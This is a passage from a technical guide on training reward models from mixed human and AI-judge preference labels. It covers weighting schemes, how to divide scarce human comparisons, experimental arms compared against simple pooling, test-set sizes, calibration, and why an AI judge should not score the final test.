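which equals the number of examples when all the weights are the same. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 2 give 75% of it. If the value falls to a few percent, the weights have collapsed. It is worth computing for each source separately, because weights that look healthy overall may hide the loss of most of the human comparisons.

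Driss and colleagues also ran their procedure with a weight update after every training step, which makes it a version of one-step reweighting. This did much worse than using longer segments, and they suggest that it may explain some earlier disappointing results with learned weights. One-step reweighting has worked well on images, but those networks trained for 60,000 steps or more with freshly calculated weights, whereas a reward model is trained on each comparison only once, so the two findings don't conflict. For preference data, the evidence favours either a grid of complete runs or metagradients over long segments.

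### Dividing the human labels

Every human comparison in the validation set is one fewer to train on. Driss and colleagues tested this trade-off. They started with 33,000 Arena votes for training and varied how many of 6,796 STEM pairs were also available, from a quarter to all of them. They compared training on all the available STEM pairs, using them all to learn weights, and using 250 to learn weights while training on the rest. The last option had the lowest test loss regardless of how many STEM pairs were available.

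Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that validating with only 15 clean images lowered accuracy by only about 2% compared with larger validation sets, and that using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning directly on clean images required about 1,000 to reach similar accuracy. Validation needs fewer images because they are used only to identify useful training data, not to teach the model the whole task.

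Driss and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear regression when half of the source labels have a systematic error. As the source data grow, the error goes to zero if the trusted examples are used to select the best subset of the source, but not if the model is trained on the source and then fine-tuned on the trusted examples. Four trusted examples are enough, because only two features matter in the limit. The theorem assumes that the selection finds the best subset, which no practical method guarantees.

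A split of 250 may not suit other settings, because it was the only one tried and the smallest budget was about 1,700 pairs. The STEM pairs also differed in subject from the Arena votes, so even a few could show which votes were relevant. The signal is probably weaker when the human validation labels resemble the training data and the only problem is the judge's errors. Noisy labels weaken it further. With a flip rate of 0.15, it takes about twice as many validation pairs to get the same information.

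The final test needs more pairs than the choice of weights. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.10/n), which is 2 percentage points for 250 pairs and 1 point for 1,000. A team with 5,000 human comparisons might therefore divide them as follows:

| Purpose | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Training | 3,500 |
| Choosing weights | 250 |
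| Deciding when to stop and which settings to use | 250 |
| Final test | 1,000 |

The team should draw all four sets at random from the same pool and keep all comparisons that share a prompt in the same set. With only 1,000 human comparisons, learning thousands of weights isn't sensible. For a grid search over one ratio, the team can use a single set of about 250 comparisons both to choose the weight and to decide when to stop. Once the weights and settings are fixed, the comparisons used to choose them can join the training data for the final run, but the test comparisons can't. The final run must then have a fixed length, because the added comparisons can no longer be used to decide when to stop.

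## Testing a weighted loss against simple pooling

Source weights, noise-aware losses and corrected labels all take more work than simple pooling. Before relying on one of them, a team should train several models that use the same labels in different ways, and test them all on human comparisons held out from training.

### The arms

The table lists six versions, or arms, of the running example. Each trains on a total of 155,000 pairs, about 1,210 batches of 128.

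| Arm | Passes over the human and AI pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 3.4 and 0 | To find out whether the AI labels help at all |
| AI only | 0 and 1.4 | To find out whether the human labels help |
| Pooled | 1 and 1 | The default to beat |
| Equal shares | 1 and 1, with weights 1.72 and 0.70 | A weight that needs no measurement |
| Weighted or noise-aware | 1 and 1 | The candidate |
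| AI first, then human | 1, then 1 | Order as a substitute for a weight |

The human-only arm is needed to distinguish a loss that makes good use of the AI labels from one that gives them little weight. The equal-shares arm's weight depends only on the dataset sizes, so if it does as well as the candidate, the team didn't need to measure flip rates.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) suggested training on AI feedback first and human feedback afterwards, but didn't try it. This order needs no explicit weight, but the length and learning rate of the human stage determine how far it overrides the AI stage, so both settings need tuning, as a weight does.

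The order of training stages can matter a lot. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a model with DPO on one part of Anthropic's dialogue data and then with PPO on the other, and reached an average reward of 2.80. Reversing the stages lowered the reward to 2.32, below the 2.51 from PPO alone. But the two parts didn't separate human labels from AI labels, and the reversal also changed which algorithm came first, so the result is weak evidence about the best order for label sources.

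### Keeping the comparison fair

Every arm should have access to the same human labels, including any used to choose weights. If the weighted arm learns its weights from 3,000 validation pairs, those pairs should also be available as training data for the pooled and human-only arms.

The arms should also train for the same number of steps. When Driss and colleagues compared learned weights with methods that discard data, they repeated the remaining pairs to restore each dataset to its original size. Repeating pairs in a human-only arm risks overfitting, which may have happened in the image tests by Pham and colleagues. A team can save each model at regular intervals and keep the version that does best on a separate stopping set.

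The pooled arm should get as many tuning runs as the weighted arm. Suppose a team tries five human weights and picks the best one on 250 pairs. If any two of the five models differ in correctness on 10% of pairs, the winner will score about 1.6 points above the average of the five, even if all five are equally good. Testing the winner on fresh pairs removes this bias, but the weighted arm has still had five chances to find good settings. The pooled arm should also get five runs, for example with different learning rates.

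### How many test pairs

Test both models on the same pairs. A pair counts +1 if only the first model ranks it correctly, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. If the models differ in correctness on a fraction d of n pairs and have similar accuracy, each pair's count has a variance of about d, so the standard error of the accuracy difference is

√(d/n)

For d = 10%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 500 pairs and 0.45 with 5,000. If each model were instead tested on a separate set of 500 pairs, and both were 68% accurate, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors. Miller also recommends working out in advance how large a difference the test can detect.

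To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 7.85 · d/δ² pairs. Noisy test labels raise this number because a flipped label credits the wrong model. A human flip rate of 0.15 shrinks the measured difference to 70% of its true size, while d stays the same. The table assumes d = 10%.

| True difference in accuracy | Test pairs, perfect labels | Test pairs, 15% flips |
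|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,780 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 16,000 |

At $1.30 per comparison, the largest of these test sets would cost about $21,000, so most teams will have to settle for detecting differences of 2 or 3 points.

Pairs that share a prompt carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related items when it estimates uncertainty.

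The formula also omits variation between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds, using three seeds per arm gives a standard error of 0.41 points from training alone. This raises the total standard error for 5,000 test pairs from 0.45 to 0.61 points.

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six were equally good, at least one comparison would still look significant at the 5% level about 37% of the time. The simplest protection is to decide beforehand which two or three comparisons matter, such as the candidate against pooling and against human-only training. Otherwise, a team can adjust the results for the number of comparisons, as *evalci* does, or begin with a single test of whether the arms differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test and shows that with two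 models it is equivalent to Miller's paired comparison.

### Accuracy, loss and calibration

Because random flips shrink the margins, they can make the Bradley-Terry loss worse without affecting accuracy.

For example, suppose that 80% of people prefer A in every pair, that human labels have no flips and that the AI judge has a flip rate of 0.319. The next table shows what happens with unlimited data.

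| Arm | Fitted probability for A | Accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.800 | 80% | 0.500 |
| Pooled | 0.664 | 80% | 0.546 |
| AI only | 0.609 | 80% | 0.585 |

All three models rank every pair the same way, yet their losses differ considerably. A team can remove most of this effect by multiplying each model's margins by one constant, fitted on the stopping set, before computing the test loss. If an arm's loss is still higher after that, its ranking is probably worse.

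A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives A a probability of, say, 80%, people choose A about 80% of the time. A model that gives every pair 50% can be perfectly calibrated when the order of the responses is random, but it is useless for ranking. Calibration is therefore worth reporting only alongside accuracy.

### The trained language model

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Lee and colleagues trained separate reward models on human and AI labels, then used each to train a language model (the policy). On summaries, the human-trained reward model agreed with 79.3% of held-out human choices and the AI-trained one with 74.2%, but raters were evenly split between the two policies. On harmlessness, the AI-trained reward model was again less accurate (69.7% against 72.1%), yet its policy gave harmless responses 88% of the time,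 compared with 76% for the policy trained with the human-labeled reward model.

An AI judge labelled the training data for two reward models, using a short prompt for one and a detailed prompt with step-by-step reasoning for the other. The short-prompt model was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed-prompt model 59% of the time.

Later work supports this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The language models trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning and found a correlation of only 0.366 between their accuracy and the results of training with them. Those accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and a range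 that narrow tends to weaken a correlation, but the arms of a weighting test may be just as close in accuracy.

One reason is that accuracy treats all ranking errors as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless in reinforcement learning and some help. Versions of accuracy that account for this usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

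The leading arms need a second test, in which people compare the trained policies' outputs on new prompts. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The analysis should also check how much response length affects the win rate. Lee and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how often a policy would win if both responses were equally long, and this lowered the human-feedback policy's win rate over the starting model from 73% to 61%.

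### Why an AI judge should not score the test

If the AI judge that labelled the training data also labelled the test data, a model would score higher for learning the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, where the judge is biased against the short, correct answer A, a pooled model ranks B higher. Human test labels would agree with that ranking 30% of the time, but the judge's labels would agree 80% of the time. Testing on the judge's labels would therefore favour whichever arm gave the AI labels the most weight.

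A different judge may not be independent enough. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from models related to the judge. The judge and the data generator are related if they are the same model, if one is derived from the other, or if they belong to the same family. Judges from unrelated families may still share biases, such as a preference for elaborate answers.

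Human labels can correct a judge's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates from a human-labelled sample how often the judge recognises a good result (its sensitivity) and a bad one (its specificity), and uses both to adjust its verdicts. The standard correction of this kind is

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

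The paper finds that this can be more precise than using the human labels alone, especially when the judge is accurate and the rate is near one half. That should suit a comparison of two similar arms, provided each arm has its own human-labelled sample, because one may have learned more of the judge's biases than the other.

The possible reduction in human labels is also limited. Frankel and colleagues cite a proof that no unbiased correction can more than halve the number needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. An AI judge is still useful for spotting a failed run early.

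### The human and Gemini mixture

Driss and colleagues ran the closest published test of weighting human and AI comparisons, which is also the source of the running example. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter reward models on 45,000 human comparisons, on 110,000 Gemini comparisons, and on both together, first with equal weights and then with learned ones. The target was the expert set mentioned earlier, made up of difficult, specialised prompts from Arena. It had 3,000 human comparisons for learning the weights and 547 for testing.

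With equal weights, training on human comparisons alone gave the lowest test loss, followed by the mixture and then Gemini comparisons alone. With learned weights, the mixture gave the lowest loss of all, and the loss from Gemini comparisons alone was much closer to the loss from human comparisons alone.

The unweighted result is a clear reason for caution about pooling. Each run made one pass over its data, so the human-only model beat the pooled model despite training for only about 350 steps, compared with about 1,210. In the pooled run, the test loss barely fell until the weights began to change. However, the three arms finished in the same order as in the table of losses above, where every arm ranked the pairs equally well, so some or all of the difference may come from shrunken margins. Comparing the models' accuracy would help to settle this, although 547 test pairs are only enough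 to reliably detect differences of about 4 points or more.

To separate label quality from quantity, Driss and colleagues also compared 77,000 human labels, 77,000 Gemini labels on different pairs, and the two sets together. The paper plots the losses but doesn't discuss their order. In the main experiment, however, Gemini's labels did worse than the human labels even though there were more than twice as many of them, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference.

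The equal-size comparison could also help show how reliable Arena votes are. If the votes were perfect and Gemini's errors were random, the near-tie formula implies that pooling should order pairs slightly worse than the human labels alone (equivalent to 71,000 error-free labels against 77,000). With a human flip rate of 0.15, pooling should do much better than the human labels alone (57,000 against 38,000).

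The improvement from learned weights can't be credited to source weighting alone, because each comparison had its own weight and no arm used a single weight per source. The procedure could lower the weight of bad Gemini labels, but it could also do the same to careless human votes or favour comparisons that resembled the specialised prompts. Learned weights reduced the test loss at every dataset size when all the training labels were human, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on mixing sources.

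The weighted runs also had 3,000 more trusted comparisons on the kind of specialised prompt used in the test. About 5.5% of Arena's data consists of such prompts, so a random sample of 45,000 would contain roughly 2,500. The weighted runs therefore had more than twice as many human labels on these prompts.

A follow-up needs a few more arms:

- Pooling, with the 3,000 extra comparisons added to the training data.
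- One human weight, chosen on those 3,000 comparisons.
- The learned weights, shuffled at random among comparisons from the same source. This preserves each source's share of the loss but removes any information about individual comparisons.

If the shuffled weights did nearly as well as the originals, a single weight per source would be enough. I can't predict the result with much confidence, but the test requires only one more ordinary training run.

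### Mixing without weights

Lee and colleagues tested simple pooling in 2023. They trained one reward model on human comparisons of summaries and another on the same comparisons plus a set labelled by PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They then used each reward model to train a policy. Human raters preferred the policy based on human labels alone to the starting model 74% of the time, and the policy based on pooled labels 71% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, the pooled one won 48% of the time. These differences weren't statistically significant, but there is no sign in them that the AI labels helped. Adjusted for length, the win rates against the starting model were 67% and 61%.

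*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) comes close to testing a grid of different proportions of human and synthetic comparisons. It trained an AI judge, not a reward model, on human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset and synthetic ones made with Llama 3 70B. It scored the judge on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models and judges.

| Synthetic : human | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 83.5 |
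| 5:1 | 85.8 |
| 2:1 | 83.3 |
| 1:1 | 84.2 |
| 1:2 | 85.8 |
| 1:5 | 84.7 |
| Human only | 85.6 |

The score rises and falls with no visible trend. A real effect of the ratio should be fairly smooth, so these differences look mostly like noise. It would be a mistake to pick 5:1 because it tied for the highest score.

**The number of human labels.** In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) studied labels that are much cheaper than an AI judge's. They combined simple rules, such as preferring longer responses or ones with fewer offensive words, into a model that labelled pairs automatically. They then added these labels to human-labelled sets of different sizes. The table shows F1, a measure of classification accuracy, in percent. The first four rows use Anthropic's dialogue comparisons (HH-RLHF).

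| Human labels | Human only | Best mixture (rule-based labels added) | All rule-based labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 (988) | 51.6 |
| 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 52.2 |
| 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| 898 (MT-Bench) | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

On HH-RLHF, the rules matched human choices only 53% of the time. Adding 130,248 labels from the rules to 14,472 human labels produced a worse model than training on a tenth as many human labels alone. Labels this weak can make a model worse just by outnumbering the good ones. Today's AI judges are far more accurate, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to them.

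The small gains for the two smallest HH-RLHF sets are doubtful because each comes from the best of nine mixtures, chosen using the evaluation data itself. The MT-Bench gain is larger, and all 13 mixtures beat the human-only model. But they were all compared with a single baseline run on only 386 pairs, so an unlucky baseline could account for part of the improvement. The new prompts and responses that came with the added data may also have contributed.

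For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used human labels to decide which AI labels to trust. In the first stage, they trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and sent similar pairs to AI judges, whose prompts included related examples with human labels. After eight rounds, a second stage processed millions of existing pairs without further human work. One filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data, and also with either the AI judges or the best reward model so far.

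In an early version of the project, training on 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model. Liu and colleagues then tested parts of the method in the first round. Filtering with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

The annotators' working conditions also affected the score. The initial model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 after curation by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when annotators also had search engines, AI assistants and detailed guidelines. All of these models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A team with carelessly made human labels may therefore gain more by improving them than by changing the loss, though these scores come from benchmarks, not fresh human comparisons.

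HyPER, introduced in *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), sends each pair either to a person or to an AI judge. The researchers first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs with both human and GPT-4 labels. They trained reward models on different mixtures of those labels and used the results to fit a regression. The regression predicts a mixture's RewardBench score from how many of its human-labelled pairs have particular features, such as long prompts or similar responses. HyPER then simulates many mixtures and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

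On MultiPref, a mixture of human and AI labels, with about 37% from humans, beat human labels alone, and results were similar on other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for AI.

This is encouraging for weights that depend on content, since routing is an extreme version of them in which each pair gets a label from only one source. But RewardBench was used both to choose the mixture and to measure its success, so a test on new human comparisons would be more convincing.

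### Diagnosing a disappointing result

When a test gives an unexpected result, comparing several arms usually narrows down the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human comparisons falls as AI data grow | The judge has a systematic bias, or very weak labels outnumber good ones | Raise the human weight, filter the AI labels or correct them with human ones |
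| Test loss rises with the AI share but accuracy doesn't change | Random flips shrink the margins | Rescale the margins, or use a flip-aware loss |
| The weighted arm beats pooling but not human-only training | The weight mainly suppresses the AI labels | Check the judge's agreement with people by topic, or drop its labels |
| The advantage over pooling disappears when pooling gets a new learning rate | The weights changed the average step size | Rescale the weights to average 1 |
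| Validation loss falls but test loss rises | The weights overfit the validation set | Learn fewer weights or stop earlier |
| Very different weights give nearly the same model | The model fits almost every training label | Train for fewer passes or add regularization |
| A high human weight improves training accuracy on human pairs but lowers test accuracy | The model memorises the human pairs | Lower the weight or stop earlier |
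| Margins keep growing under a noise-aware loss | The assumed flip rate is too high, or the loss has no lower bound | Lower the flip rate, stop earlier or penalise large margins |
| AI-first training ends up no better than human-only training | The human stage erases what the model learned from AI labels | Shorten the human stage or lower its learning rate |
| An AI judge prefers the new model but people don't | The model has learned the judge's biases | Score the test with human labels |
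| The reward model is more accurate but the policy is no better | The remaining errors affect responses that the policy often writes | Collect human comparisons of the policy's own responses |
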